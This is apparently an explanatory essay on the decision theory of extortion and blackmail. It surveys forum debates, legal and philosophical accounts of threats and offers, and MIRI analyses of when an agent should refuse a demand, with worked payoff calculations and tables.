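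The two bystanders say the same thing and ask for the same sum, 1,000, so the child's parent has to guess which kind they are facing. Suppose saving the child is worth 100,000 to the parent, and the bystander would help a parent who was sure to refuse with probability g. A policy of paying is worth 100,000 − 1,000 = 99,000, and a policy of refusing is worth 100,000g, so refusing is better only if g is above 0.99. A parent who is 95 percent sure the bystander is bluffing should therefore pay, although on MBlume's account the demand is very probably blackmail. An agent that refuses whenever it thinks blackmail is more likely than not will do badly when the harm is much larger than the price.

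Another reader explained the example by morality, taking extortion to mean demanding payment for what one already owes, or more payment than one should. On this view, the default is that the bystander saves the child, because a person should. A wife who demands money for being faithful is extorting her husband, since she is supposed to be faithful, but if she wants a divorce and would otherwise leave, she may accept payment to stay. Selling food is ordinary trade until the buyers become so poor that the seller ought to give it away.

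This probably comes closer to how people use the word "extortion", but it is a worse guide to when to refuse. If Clippy has the same duty to help as anyone else, its demand is extortion too. But Clippy doesn't care about the duty, so a parent who refuses on principle loses the child. People also disagree about who owes what. Larks mentioned firefighters' strikes, in which the city and the union each accuse the other of endangering the public. Presumably the city treats normal service as the default, while the union treats decent pay as the default.

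### Disagreement about the baseline

Richard Kennaway thought such disputes were exaggerated. Replying to Armstrong, he argued that a threat leaves its target worse off than if nobody had made it, whether the target yields or refuses, while someone who turns down an offer to sell is exactly where they were before. He held that the baseline is the state of things before the negotiation, an objective fact that both parties know.

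Armstrong had hoped to find a difference between threats and offers that didn't depend on a baseline. He compared "pay your taxes, and the police will protect you from criminals" with "pay your taxes, and the police won't smash up your shop". He assumed that paying led to the same future in both cases, as did not paying, so that only the baseline differed. He added that people rarely agree on the baseline, especially after long dealings with one another. Kennaway replied that any border looks blurry up close, and that this need not stop anyone from drawing one.

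Nesov raised a more damaging objection. Suppose a landslide is already heading for someone's uninsured house when the negotiation begins. If the baseline is the still-intact house, an offer to divert the landslide for a fee counts as a threat, since the owner ends up poorer either way. The baseline therefore has to be a forecast of what would have happened otherwise. But the other party's decision to do harm was also already coming before the negotiation, and Nesov asked how it differs from the landslide.

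One possible answer is to compare the actual world with one where the other party never modeled the owner. The landslide still happens in that world, but a threat that depends on a prediction about the owner is never made. This comparison seems to capture what Kennaway had in mind better than his own wording does, though it has the same problem with the friend who charges for a gift.

Custom can settle whether a proposal is blackmail when a forecast can't. In an example from *Semi-open thread: blackmail*, a couple must do the dishes and the laundry, and the laundry is more work. If nobody knows whose turn it is for either, "if you do the dishes I will do the laundry" is a fair proposal. If the speaker customarily does the laundry and only the dishes are in question, refusing to do the laundry unless the other person does the dishes is blackmail. The two proposals can lead to the same division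 of chores. The participant who offered the example concluded that one can't define blackmail without assuming a status quo.

The commenter who asked what would have happened if no deal had seemed possible also pointed out that an extorter wants the target to think things would then have been much worse, just as a seller wants buyers to think the goods are more valuable than they are. The racketeer, for example, would like people on the street to believe that he patrols it only for the money.

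### A gift followed by a threat

A difficulty remains when the same party both helps and harms the agent. Suppose a toolmaker studies an agent, makes it a tool worth 300, and then threatens to destroy the tool unless the agent pays 250. If the toolmaker had never modeled the agent, the agent would have nothing. If the agent pays, it is 50 better off than in that world, so the demand passes the test even though it looks like plain extortion.

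Philosophers of coercion have worked on a similar problem. *Coercive Offers* compares what a person can expect from acting and from not acting, with and without a proposal. If someone says "I will kill you if and only if you do A", doing A becomes worse and not doing A stays the same, so the proposal is a threat. If someone promises $10 for doing A, doing A becomes better, so the proposal is an offer. The paper also covers "throffers", which combine a threat with an offer.

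Applied to the toolmaker, this method gives different results depending on where the proposal begins:

| | Pay | Don't pay |
|---|---|---|
| Given the proposal | 50 | 0 |
| Independently of the demand, with the tool already delivered | 50 | 300 |
| Independently of the whole scheme, tool included | −250 | 0 |

The proposal is a threat if the baseline is the situation after the delivery, because it makes not paying worse by 300 and leaves paying unchanged. It is an offer if the baseline is the situation before the delivery, since paying is then better by 300 and not paying is unchanged.

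Always measuring from the moment of the demand protects an agent from the toolmaker but leaves it to die in Parfit's desert. The driver would ask for her $1,000 only after giving the lift, and measured from their arrival in town, paying her is a pure loss. She foresees that the agent would refuse, so she drives on without it.

The right choice depends on whether a refuser would have received the tool. If the toolmaker makes tools for every agent it studies and threatens only those it expects to pay, refusers keep the full 300 and payers keep 50. If it makes tools only for agents it expects to pay, refusers get nothing, and the scheme amounts to selling a tool for 250. The agent should refuse in the first case and pay in the second, although paying would leave it 50 ahead of the never-modeled world in both. MBlume's comparison gives the right answers if "unresponsive" means refusing, but the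 agent must again know what the toolmaker does with refusers.

A genuine sale can pass the test even when its terms are very bad for the buyer. Armstrong imagined someone who owns a bauble that can save a civilisation and commits to rejecting any offer below 99.9 percent of everything the civilisation has. The buyers would keep a thousandth of it, which is still more than they would have if the owner had never modeled them. Yudkowsky classed this as a problem of dividing the gains from trade. He thought that if an even split is the natural one, it may well be rational to refuse any price much above half. So an agent may have reason to refuse a demand even when paying would leave it far better off than the baseline.

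Another commenter, wedrifid, took this further and proposed that calling something blackmail is how it feels to decide to defect in an ultimatum game. In that game, one player proposes a division of a sum, and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Nesov called wedrifid's proposal "a satisfactory reduction". He explained that in 2010 he had been trying to avoid definitions that appeal to the status quo, a concept that seemed to him about as confusing as blackmail itself. The status quo still influences which division people consider fair in the ultimatum game, but the definition no longer has to depend entirely on it.

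## Whether the harm is planned only to extract payment (2010–2016)

People who want to define extortion without the default outcome used in *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* usually ask why the other party would do the harm. If the only reason is to influence the payer, they call the demand extortion. The forum member wedrifid put this in terms of a party's best alternative to a negotiated agreement, a bargaining term for the best result the party can get without a deal. On wedrifid's account, a blackmailer does something worse for itself than this alternative in order to influence its target, whether the act is torture or something much milder.

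Suppose that carrying out the harm in the standard extortion case would leave the extorter 50 worse off. If no deal were possible, the extorter would do nothing and lose nothing, so it is threatening to take that loss in the hope of getting the agent's 1,000. A shopkeeper who turns down £5 for a £20 lamp, by contrast, is doing what suits him best, because another customer will pay the full price.

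wedrifid's opponent replied that a blackmailer may be able to change its own alternatives. It could rewrite itself, create another agent to do the bargaining, or simply act as if it had done one of these things. Suppose the extorter rewrites itself so that it gains 100 from the harm for its own sake. The harm is now its best alternative, and its demand looks like an offer to give up a pleasure for a fee. wedrifid maintained that threats and offers differ even when nobody predicts anybody, and that they become equivalent only when parties are dividing the gains from trade. This doesn't deal with the rewritten extorter. One could apply the test to the rewriting too, since the extorter had no reason to acquire the new taste except to get paid for not indulging it. But then the target has to know how the extorter came by its preferences.

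Yudkowsky thought that rational agents should not make precommitments, and that a definition of blackmail that worked in a world without precommitments would be pretty good. Armstrong answered that other options can play the same role. Two parties might each have built, or not built, various objects that the other likes or dislikes, and he knew of no theory that distinguished blackmail from dividing the gains.

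### Two noisy neighbours

One forum member compared two neighbours who play loud music. The first loves it loud but will turn it down for $10. The second plays it loud so that people will pay him $10 to stop. Suppose the noise does $30 worth of harm to the listener.

| | Neighbour who loves loud music | Neighbour who wants the $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Listener pays | −10 | −10 |
| Listener refuses once the music is on | −30 | −30 |
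| Neighbour knows beforehand that the listener will refuse | −30 | 0 |

Once the music is on, the listener has the same choice in both cases. But the second neighbour would never have turned it up for a listener he expected to refuse. The listener does better with a policy of paying the music lover and refusing the second neighbour.

*Blackmail*, by the legal philosopher Mitchell Berman (2011), recounts a similar example from Nozick (1974). A neighbour plans to put up a structure on his own land, and someone pays him not to. If the neighbour wanted the structure, Nozick counts the exchange as productive. If he made the plan only to sell his abstention, Nozick counts it as unproductive, because the buyer gets relief from a plan that would not have existed without the prospect of payment. Berman points out that an exchange can be unproductive in this sense without involving a threat. Someone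 may spend $16 on four unwanted boxes of Girl Scout cookies to avoid looking mean when a co-worker is taking orders. The buyer wishes the co-worker had never mentioned the cookies, but the co-worker hasn't threatened anyone.

The forum member with the noisy neighbours tried to turn the example into a definition, under which an offer is extortion if the recipient would probably have done best had the person making it been certain of refusal, and that person knows this. Critics soon found cases that fit the definition but didn't seem like extortion. In one, Alice, who has always done the chores in the apartment she shares with Bob, announces that she will go on strike unless he does half. Bob would have done best if Alice had been sure he would never clean, so the definition classifies her as an extorter. wedrifid's test also classifies her as one if she would rather clean alone than live in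 a mess, because she is then threatening to make herself worse off to influence Bob. The forum member replied that Alice might move out, or might prefer a messy but fair household, in which case Bob would gain nothing by refusing.

Another critic compared a woman who would kick and scratch anyone who snatched her purse with a child who throws tantrums in shops until a parent buys a toy. The thief and the parent would each do better by being visibly determined to ignore the trouble. The critic called only the child an extortionist, because the woman is keeping something she has a right to. This distinction depends on rights, which the definition had tried to avoid.

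In the apartment example, a demand can also be fair and still be worth refusing. If Alice would keep cleaning for someone who never helps, a selfish Bob gains by being someone who never helps. Choosing a good policy and deciding whom to blame may therefore require different tests.

### The Baron and the Countess

In July 2013 Armstrong stated the criterion formally in *Duller blackmail definitions*. The criterion applies when someone commits to doing X unless the target does Y. Doing X is against that person's own interest, so they would not do it if they knew the target would never do Y. The target would also prefer they had not committed to it. Armstrong tested the criterion in a comic story about a Baron who keeps scheming against his lover, the Countess.

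The Baron first gives their love letters to his Acolyte, with orders to publish them unless the Countess hands over a priceless vase. Publication would embarrass both lovers, so the order makes sense only as a way to get the vase. This is ordinary blackmail, and the definition fits. (A servant breaks the vase, so the Acolyte has to publish the letters anyway.)

In the later cases, the definition fits conduct that few people would call blackmail, including a good deal of ordinary dealing. The Countess acquires the left one of a pair of winged sandals, which is nearly worthless without the right one. The Baron remembers seeing the right one in a shop and hurries to buy it so that he can sell it to her at an inflated price. He has no other use for it, and she would rather he left it in the shop for her to buy.

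Then the Baron remembers that he has already bought the shop with everything in it and ordered the contents donated to charity. He cancels the donation just in time. He would not bother if it didn't affect what the Countess might pay, so the definition applies again, although he has only kept his own property. Armstrong used this case to challenge Kennaway's objective baseline, since the Baron still owned the sandal but was changing the status quo. He accepted that ownership rules and contract law set a starting point for bargaining, but doubted that any intrinsic definition determines which one they set. Kennaway thought the case was clear, because the Countess had never owned the sandal and the Baron was only securing it before offering it for sale. English law once had names for such practices, including forestalling and engrossing, but Kennaway noted that they are no longer illegal.

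A puppy has chewed up the sandal, so the Baron pays the god Hephaestus to make another. While Hephaestus is busy, the Countess can't go to him herself. As before, the Baron spends something only to get her money and leaves her with fewer options, but this time he has also had something useful made.

The new sandal costs him 19.98 silver pieces. He publicly commits to taking no less than 20 by ordering the Acolyte to kill his prize kangaroo if he doesn't get it. Since he would make a profit at 19.99, the commitment makes sense only as a way to extract more. He then realises that his costs were at least 200, so he is asking for a tenth of what he spent. The definition still applies, because he can't recover those costs by keeping the sandal, and any price is better for him than none. Finally, he considers giving the Countess the sandal but decides against it, and Armstrong asks whether withholding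 the gift is also blackmail.

The short version has the same puzzle without the gods. Armstrong owns a MacGuffin, an object that matters only because someone wants it, and values it at £9. If he commits to rejecting every offer of £10 or less, this is blackmail under the definition. If he valued it at £11, he would reject £10 anyway, so the definition would not apply. But if he had paid £500 for it and the buyer valued it at £1,000, holding out for a good price would seem reasonable, even though the formal structure is the same as with the letters.

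Oscar Cunningham suggested calling a commitment blackmail if it makes the target wish they had committed first, and publicly, to not giving in. Armstrong replied that this covered every example he had come up with, including the ones he wanted to exclude. Cunningham then concluded that all of them are problems of dividing a gain. Selling the MacGuffin creates a gain of £991 to divide, the difference between £9 and £1,000. If publishing the letters would cost the Baron M and the Countess N, destroying the letters saves M + N. The obvious division is for each to keep what they save, which means the Baron destroys the letters and asks for nothing. Cunningham thought the Baron's demand seems like blackmail because he asks for more than this division gives him.

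If the Baron could foresee that the Countess would never pay him a markup, he would not buy the sandal, cancel the donation or hire Hephaestus, and she might get the sandal more cheaply from the shop, the charity or the god. A policy of refusing can therefore serve her well even where "blackmail" seems the wrong word. But the Baron could also commit to never accepting a low price, and if the Countess foresaw this, she would have a reason to pay the markup.

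The criterion can also leave out cases that people call blackmail. A reader of the story described a plot from the television series *24*. A president's former wife has evidence of a crime that he helped her cover up. She can't credibly threaten to publish it, since she would suffer more than he would. Instead she sells it to his rival in an election, who tells the president to withdraw or see it published. The rival would gain by publishing, so he isn't threatening to act against his own interest, and the sale benefits both him and the former wife. But wedrifid thought a president who followed timeless decision theory would refuse. The rival would then publish, and the former wife would go to prison. She would foresee this and never sell the evidence. The part of the scheme that depends on the president's policy is therefore the sale, not the rival's decision to publish.

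### Photographers who intend nothing

Armstrong later described a series of photographers in which the motive gradually disappears. The first photographs an adulterous couple and sells the pictures back to them for a lot of money, which is plain blackmail. The second happens to catch a couple in the background while photographing someone else, and charges them a reasonable fee to suppress the picture. The third deliberately spends time where lovers often meet, to earn extra cash. In the last case, the photographers have no such plan, but those who work elsewhere can't make a profit and change jobs, leaving only those near the lovers.

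Suppose a photographer outside a hotel spends 110 a week, earns 100 from ordinary pictures, and receives 30 from embarrassed couples, for a profit of 20. If couples stopped paying, he would lose 10 a week and eventually quit. He may have chosen the hotel for its light and never thought about adultery, but he is still there only because couples pay. He would pass a test of his intentions, but if couples in general refused to pay, there would be fewer photographers outside hotels.

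One couple's refusal would hardly affect his income. Refusal matters more if other couples reason the same way, since an agent that follows functional decision theory treats their choices as depending on the same output as its own. Selection can then connect the demand to the agent's policy even though no photographer predicts anything.

But selection also keeps bakers in business, and nobody concludes that we should refuse to pay for bread. Both the bakers and the photographers would leave if people stopped paying them, but the bakers' customers would go without bread, while the couples would be better off. So even when a party is there only because people pay it, one still has to ask whether its absence would be a loss.

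A commenter on the series proposed that extortion means spending resources to improve one's bargaining position at the other side's expense. This definition requires an account of who is entitled to what. The commenter wanted to assign rights so that people would not need to bargain afterwards, either by making photographers liable for such pictures or by expecting couples to take precautions, whichever was more sensible. Assigning rights this way requires guessing how the bargaining would have ended. The commenter thought it was obvious beforehand that negotiations over Soviet missiles in Cuba would end with their removal. Two others disagreed, and one of them cited the precedent of Turkey.

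### Contrived threats in law

Courts face a related problem when someone threatens to do something lawful unless another person agrees to a contract. In *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings* (2016), the law professor Einer Elhauge proposes that such a threat is coercive only if it is contrived, meaning that the person making it would not have done the act if threats were impossible. Someone who would have done it even then is giving an uncontrived warning.

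Elhauge's main example is a 1902 American court case. Some fishermen agreed in San Francisco to work a season in Alaska for $50 plus two cents for each salmon. Once there, they threatened to stop work unless the company raised the $50 to $100. The company had invested $150,000 in a cannery and could not replace them before the short season ended, so it agreed. The court refused to enforce the new terms. As Elhauge reads the findings, the fishermen had no good reason to leave. They would have lost their wages, paid for their own journey home and risked being sued, so if they had been unable to make a threat, they would have gone on fishing. He then supposes that another firm in Alaska had offered them $90. They would then have left anyway, and telling the company would have benefited both sides, since the fishermen would get $100 and the company would keep its crew.

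Elhauge gives a general version of the argument. Let C be the original contract, M the modified one and T the threatened action. The recipient of the threat prefers C to M and M to T in both cases. They differ in how the threatener ranks the three:

- Contrived threat: M > C > T
- Uncontrived warning: M > T > C

If the law prevents a contrived threat, the threatener goes back to C, which the recipient prefers. If it prevents a warning, the threatener does T, and both sides lose the chance of M. Under the fixed-pay figures, the fishermen who have a rival offer value the outcomes at 100, 90 and 50, so they are giving a warning.

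The test does not depend on the threatener's purpose, although Elhauge accepts that having no reason to do the harm is strong evidence that one would not have done it. Nor does it depend on whether the threat is credible. Someone who holds a gun to a person's head may have only a one percent chance of firing, but that is enough to get a signature. A supplier may withhold goods one day at a time because each day's delay makes the customer more likely to give in. People can also take on debts, bind themselves or work themselves into a rage so that they will carry out a threat. Elhauge counts a threat as contrived if the threatener would not have taken these steps without the chance to make it. The economist Thomas Schelling instead asked what would have been in the threatener's interest just before the threat, so someone who had already bound himself might only be giving a warning. Under Elhauge's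 definition, that person is still making a contrived threat, and so is the extorter that rewrites itself to enjoy the harm.

Elhauge also considers ships that rescue cargo from wrecks. In 1849 three whaling ships came upon another stranded in the Arctic and bought its oil for very little. The Supreme Court refused to enforce the sale. Elhauge explains that the rescuers' threat to leave the oil behind was contrived, because they would gladly have taken it at the standard salvage rate. But suppose rescuers make their living by searching for wrecks, and the standard rate doesn't cover the cost of the search. Elhauge considers their threat to leave an uncontrived warning, because they would not have been there without the prospect of a higher price. Like the photographers outside the hotel, these rescuers are there only because people pay, but the stranded crew wants them there.

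A single demand can be partly contrived. If the price of metal rises, a manufacturer may genuinely be unwilling to supply castings at the agreed 50 cents. But if competitors facing the same costs charge 55, a threat to stop supplying them unless the buyer pays 75 is contrived. The test is inconclusive when there is no outside price for comparison, as when a firm and an employee divide the value of skills that are useful only to that firm. Any price above the seller's minimum then depends on a contrived threat by the seller, and any price below the buyer's maximum depends on a contrived threat by the buyer. The Baron and the Countess are in this position once he owns the sandal.

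Elhauge wants courts to refuse to enforce agreements that result from contrived threats, so that nobody gains by making them. A single agent's refusal to pay does not remove that gain. An extorter who threatens everyone, without predicting how anyone will respond, is making contrived threats because he would harm no one if threats were impossible, yet an agent still does better to pay him.

### What the blackmailer believes

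Berman starts from a moral puzzle. If an act is permissible, threatening to do it is usually permissible too. Telling a woman that her husband is unfaithful may be permissible, yet most people think it wrong to demand $10,000 from him for keeping quiet. Berman answers that whether an act is wrong can depend on what the person doing it believes. Someone who knows that telling the wife will hurt the husband should tell her only after thinking seriously about whether doing so is justified and reasonably concluding that it is.

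The demand for money is evidence about those beliefs. If the blackmailer had concluded that he ought to tell the wife, he would be offering to stay silent for $10,000 even though he thought silence was wrong. A person willing to do that is unlikely to have thought hard about what was right. So he probably does not sincerely believe that telling her is justified, and is therefore threatening to wrong the husband. Berman based the argument on motives in 1998 but now prefers to base it on beliefs, because someone who rightly thinks he ought to tell the wife may not wrong the husband by telling her, even out of spite.

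The inference can fail. Berman imagines a close friend of the wife who believes the wife has a right to know, but who suddenly needs money for a child's emergency operation. The friend asks the husband for the money, he refuses, and the friend tells the wife with some relief. In Berman's account, the friend does nothing wrong by telling her. A court that judged only by the demand would get this case wrong, so Berman treats the demand as evidence rather than proof.

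Berman rejects a test that relies only on what the other party would otherwise have done. The legal scholar Scott Altman had proposed that a person coerces someone if he attaches a condition to an important benefit that he would have provided anyway had he been unable to make the proposal. Berman imagines a man who is about to take an old lawnmower to the dump when a collector walks up. The man would happily give it away if he couldn't sell it, but he asks for $100. The benefit may be important to the collector, who has perhaps spent a lifetime looking for this model. Berman finds it implausible that the man is coercing the collector. The cancelled donation in Armstrong's story has much the same structure.

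Berman's approach allows the sale, because a man who reasonably thinks he is entitled to ask for money is not threatening a wrong. But Berman's test only determines whether the collector has a moral complaint, not whether he should pay. The collector gains from a policy of refusing, because the man will give him the lawnmower for free if he can tell that the collector never pays for one.

### When the other party's reasoning is the only evidence

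Acausal extortion may involve no letter, earlier contract or market price. But a target that never hears from its extorter can learn of the demand only by working out how the extorter thinks, so it may know more about the extorter's reasoning than a court could. This makes some legal rules unnecessary. For example, Elhauge explains that courts want an objective reason for a threatened act partly because anger is easy to fake. An agent with an accurate model of an angry threatener can check whether the anger would lead to the harm.

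Such an agent also has less need to infer the extorter's belief from the demand, as Berman does, since it can examine the belief directly. But knowing the belief may not be enough to decide whether to pay. An extorter who sincerely thinks the target deserves to suffer might still leave refusers alone to save himself trouble. Another might know the harm is wrong and inflict it on every refuser anyway.

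Elhauge's question is more useful because it is about what the other party would do. It needs some adapting, since an acausal extorter sends no message that anyone could forbid. The agent can model the extorter with its own response fixed as refusal and check whether the extorter still arranges the harm. This test gives the right answer even for the extorter who threatens everyone, whom the agent should pay. It also works for the photographers if the agent models how they come to be outside the hotel as well as what each is thinking.

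The main difficulty is deciding how far back the listener's model of the neighbour should begin. Suppose the neighbour who wanted $10 has trained himself to love loud music, because he foresaw that the listener would then pay. He now reasons exactly as the other neighbour does, and would play the music whether or not anyone paid. Refusing seems pointless if the listener models only this present reasoning. But if the model begins before the training, refusing matters, because the neighbour would not have trained himself to love loud music if he had foreseen a refusal, and would have stayed quiet.

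A listener who can't tell why a neighbour came to love music has to estimate the share of music lovers, s, who acquired the taste only because they expected this listener to pay. For each music lover that a paying listener would meet, the listener loses 10 by paying. A policy of refusing loses 30(1 − s) on average, because the rest would play loudly anyway. Refusing is the better policy only if s is above two thirds.

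## Losing branches that another agent creates (2015–2018)

A listener deciding whether to pay a noisy neighbour can ignore motives and ask only how the neighbour's conduct depends on the listener's policy. Two papers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI, take this approach. Neither paper defines extortion, but both favour agents that refuse it. Such an agent works out whether the outcome would be better if its decision procedure paid or if it refused.

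### Counterfactual blackmail

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), an extended version of a 2015 conference paper, describes an AI system that has grown rich on the stock market. An honest AI researcher obtains its source code and can perfectly predict its actions. The researcher has also written a virus that would crash the market, costing the system and the researcher at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus lies dormant for a day, and the system can stop it only by wiring the researcher $100 million. The researcher dislikes risk and will release the virus only once quite sure that the system will pay.

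A causal agent that learns the virus has been released pays $100 million to avoid losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. If the agent were going to refuse, the researcher would not release it and the agent would lose nothing. As with other blackmail, even a causal agent would commit to refusing if it could do so before the researcher obtained its code.

Soares and Fallenstein propose having the agent choose a whole policy, as an updateless agent does. Judged beforehand, this can't do worse than choosing each act separately, because one available policy is to do whatever looks best after each observation. Here the best policy is to refuse on seeing the virus, so an agent that sees the virus refuses. They remark that the agent behaves as if it couldn't tell whether it was looking at a real virus or was only part of the researcher's forecast.

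Soares and Fallenstein describe a variant, retro blackmail, in which choosing policies is not enough. The researcher has a copy of the agent's original code, and the agent can rewrite itself after the copy is taken but before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. If the agent would commit to refusing, the researcher could deduce this from the original code and would not release the virus. But a causal agent treats the copy's behaviour as fixed, since nothing it does now can affect the copy. If it expects the copy not to commit, it expects the virus to come, and a commitment to refuse would then raise its loss from $100 million to $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that such an agent might pay $49 million to avoid making the commitment.

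To escape, the agent has to recognise that it and the copy are running the same calculation and will therefore make the same decision about committing. The paper calls this reasoning with logical counterfactuals and concedes that nobody has a fully satisfactory formal account of it.

### Mechanical blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares use both ideas in the case of the blackmailer's program, which they call mechanical blackmail. Their functional agent, Fiona, is holding the letter that demands $1,000 to prevent $1,000,000 of damage. She imagines two worlds:

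- Her procedure pays on receiving a letter. The blackmailer foresees this and almost certainly sends one, and Fiona loses $1,000.
- Her procedure refuses on receiving a letter. A letter would now cost her $1,000,000, but the blackmailer foresees the refusal and almost certainly sends nothing, so Fiona loses nothing.

Fiona prefers the second world, so she refuses. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that she still takes the letter into account. She uses it to identify which of her procedure's outputs she is now choosing, the one for receiving a letter or the one for receiving none, but not to rule out worlds without a letter. In their view, an agent should allow for the possibility that if it acted differently, it would have observed something different. Fiona also wouldn't want to switch to causal decision theory just while she deals with the letter, because an agent that switched under pressure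 would be a tempting target.

This calculation doesn't depend on whether the demand is called blackmail. Fiona would also refuse a charity appeal if it had the same payoffs and its sender approached only people who were going to give.

### Exogenous and engineered branches

Fiona's reasoning suggests a test that separates the extorter from Omega: whether the probability of the losing branch changes with the agent's policy. In the counterfactual mugging it doesn't, so the branch is exogenous. In the standard extortion case it does, because only agents who would pay receive the demand. That branch is engineered, meaning that another party brings it about because of the agent's policy.

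| | Chance of the demand for a payer | Chance of the demand for a refuser | What a policy of paying changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual mugging | 1/2 | 1/2 | The agent gets 10,000 on heads |
| Extortion | 1 | 0 | The demand arrives |

An agent cannot avoid an exogenous branch by adopting a policy of refusing, so it only has to ask whether paying there gains it enough in other branches. Paying gains it nothing if the mugger picks tosses already known to be tails. A policy of refusing can keep the agent out of an engineered branch altogether, provided the other party predicts well.

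The termite letter is harder to classify because the agent's policy affects whether the demand is made but not whether the damage occurs. Yudkowsky and Soares call this case XOR blackmail, after the logical term for "exactly one of the two". It comes from a problem in Soares and Fallenstein in which the agent has invested in a company. The company has a 0.4 percent chance of a scandal that would cost the agent $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether the scandal is coming and asks the agent for $100 million if exactly one of two things is true: there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse.

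| | Agent that pays | Agent that refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Scandal (0.4 percent) | No message, loses $150 million | Message, loses $150 million |
| No scandal (99.6 percent) | Message, loses $100 million | No message, loses nothing |
| Average loss | $100.2 million | $0.6 million |

A payer receives the message 99.6 percent of the time and a refuser 0.4 percent of the time, so the demand is engineered. The scandal is equally likely under both policies, so the harm is exogenous and the agent should refuse to pay. An evidential agent pays anyway, as it does when it receives the termite letter.

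Causal and functional agents both refuse to pay, but for different reasons. Suppose each has received the termite letter, refused, and found termites. The causal agent believes that if it had paid, the letter would still have come and the house would still be infested. That would mean that a predictor who never errs had sent a false letter. The functional agent believes that if it had paid, it would still have had termites but would not have received the letter.

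In *termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky (signing as EY) objects to the name "XOR blackmail" because the case isn't what people normally mean by blackmail. In his version, the letter states that the predictor didn't put the termites there. He points out that the letter is a valuable free warning for an owner who refuses to pay. An extorter's target has no such reason to welcome a demand, because the extorter is the source of the danger.

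### Payers who end up better off

An agent that refused whenever its policy affected the chance of a demand would die in Parfit's desert. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the driver is 99 percent accurate at telling whether the agent will pay her $1,000 in town. Once the agent has arrived, paying brings it nothing more, so this is a losing branch. It is also engineered, because payers reach town 99 percent of the time and refusers 1 percent of the time. Yet a policy of paying is worth

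0.99 × (−1,000) + 0.01 × (−1,000,000) = −10,990,

while a policy of refusing is worth

0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × (−1,000,000) = −990,000.

The driver and the extorter both seek out payers. The driver moves them from an outcome worth −1,000,000 to one worth −1,000, while the extorter moves them from zero to −1,000. If the other party predicts perfectly, the agent should pay when payers end up better off than refusers and refuse when they end up worse off. Whether payers or refusers receive the demand more often makes no difference.

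Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the driver's case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The predictor fills the large box only for an agent that will leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full, just as the driver rescues only an agent that will pay on reaching town. Many people would pay the driver but take both boxes. They suggest this is because the visible money is tempting, whereas refusing to pay the driver would betray someone who had saved the agent's life. They don't trust intuitions that vary so much with the description.

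A commenter on Wolfgang Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* removed the moral debt from the example. Alice owes Fred $20 for walking her dog and pays him in full. Later she asks for $9 back, though she has no way to take it. She convinces him that she usually cheats people out of half their pay. In Schwarz's reconstruction, she had worked out beforehand that Fred's decision theory would recommend returning the $9, and she paid him $20 instead of $10 only because this amused her.

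Fred ends up with $11 if he is someone who returns the money and $10 if he isn't, so according to the functional calculation he should return it. The commenter meant this as an objection, and asked whether Fred is supposed to hallucinate a different sum in his pocket while he thinks about refusing. The example also shows that an agent may do best to pay even someone who is treating it unfairly. Fred gets less than the $20 Alice owed him either way, and he can't get the full amount by becoming a refuser, because Alice cheats refusers. If she cheated them out of only $5, a refuser would keep $15, and Fred should refuse.

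### How accurate an extorter has to be

Real extorters make mistakes. Suppose that one is right about each target with probability q, and always carries out its threat if the target refuses. A payer then receives the demand with probability q and loses 1,000, while a refuser receives it with probability 1 − q and loses 10,000. Refusing is the better policy when

1,000q > 10,000(1 − q),

which means when q is above 10/11, or about 91 percent.

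| Accuracy of the extorter | Average loss from paying | Average loss from refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 500 | 5,000 |
| 90 percent | 900 | 1,000 |
| 95 percent | 950 | 500 |
| 99 percent | 990 | 100 |

For a demand of c backed by a harm of h, refusing is worthwhile only if the extorter's accuracy exceeds h/(h + c). This threshold is 60 percent for the stock-market virus, where the researcher demands two thirds of the damage, and about 99.9 percent for mechanical blackmail, where the demand is a thousandth of the damage. The smaller the demand relative to the harm, the harder it is to justify refusing. If the harm is $100,000, a demand for $99,000 is worth refusing when the extorter does slightly better than chance, but a demand for $1 is worth refusing only if the extorter errs less than about once in 100,000 cases.

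A commenter on the forum post *quantum suicide decision theory and the multiverse* contrasted mechanical blackmail with Newcomb's problem, in which taking one box is the better policy even if the predictor is right only 55 percent of the time. With the usual sums, anything above 50.05 percent is enough. The commenter thought this made mechanical blackmail less relevant to real life, where nobody meets a perfect predictor. This objection is fair when the threat is a thousand times as large as the demand, but the 60 percent threshold for the virus is much easier to reach.

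The extorter's overall record can mislead an agent about its accuracy, because what matters to a refuser is how often the extorter threatens refusers. Suppose only one victim in 10,000 would refuse to pay in the mechanical blackmail, and the blackmailer runs the program on everyone without predicting anything. She expects payment each time and is right 99.99 percent of the time. Since a refusal also costs her $1,000,000, she earns

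0.9999 × 1,000 − 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = $899.90

per victim. The rare refuser receives a letter every time and would do better to pay.

The same commenter suggested that an agent worried about imperfect predictors could refuse at random, just often enough that the blackmailer makes no money on average. In the mechanical blackmail, that means refusing about once in 1,001 times. If a letter came anyway, this policy would cost about $2,000 on average, compared with $1,000 for always paying and $1,000,000 for always refusing. The policy deters the blackmailer only if she knows the odds, and someone who could predict each random choice would blackmail the agent only when it was going to pay.

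### Schwarz's objection

Schwarz, who refereed the paper on functional decision theory for a journal and recommended major revisions, thinks the theory's advice about blackmail is insane. He imagines someone who will be ruined if an indiscretion becomes public, and who can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1, once. He argues that they should obviously pay. Functional decision theory recommends refusing because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed, but this victim is already being blackmailed. "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table," Schwarz writes in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He stipulates that the blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, so even someone who would refuse might be blackmailed. The victim is also certain that nothing similar will ever happen again, so they have no reason to build a reputation for refusing.

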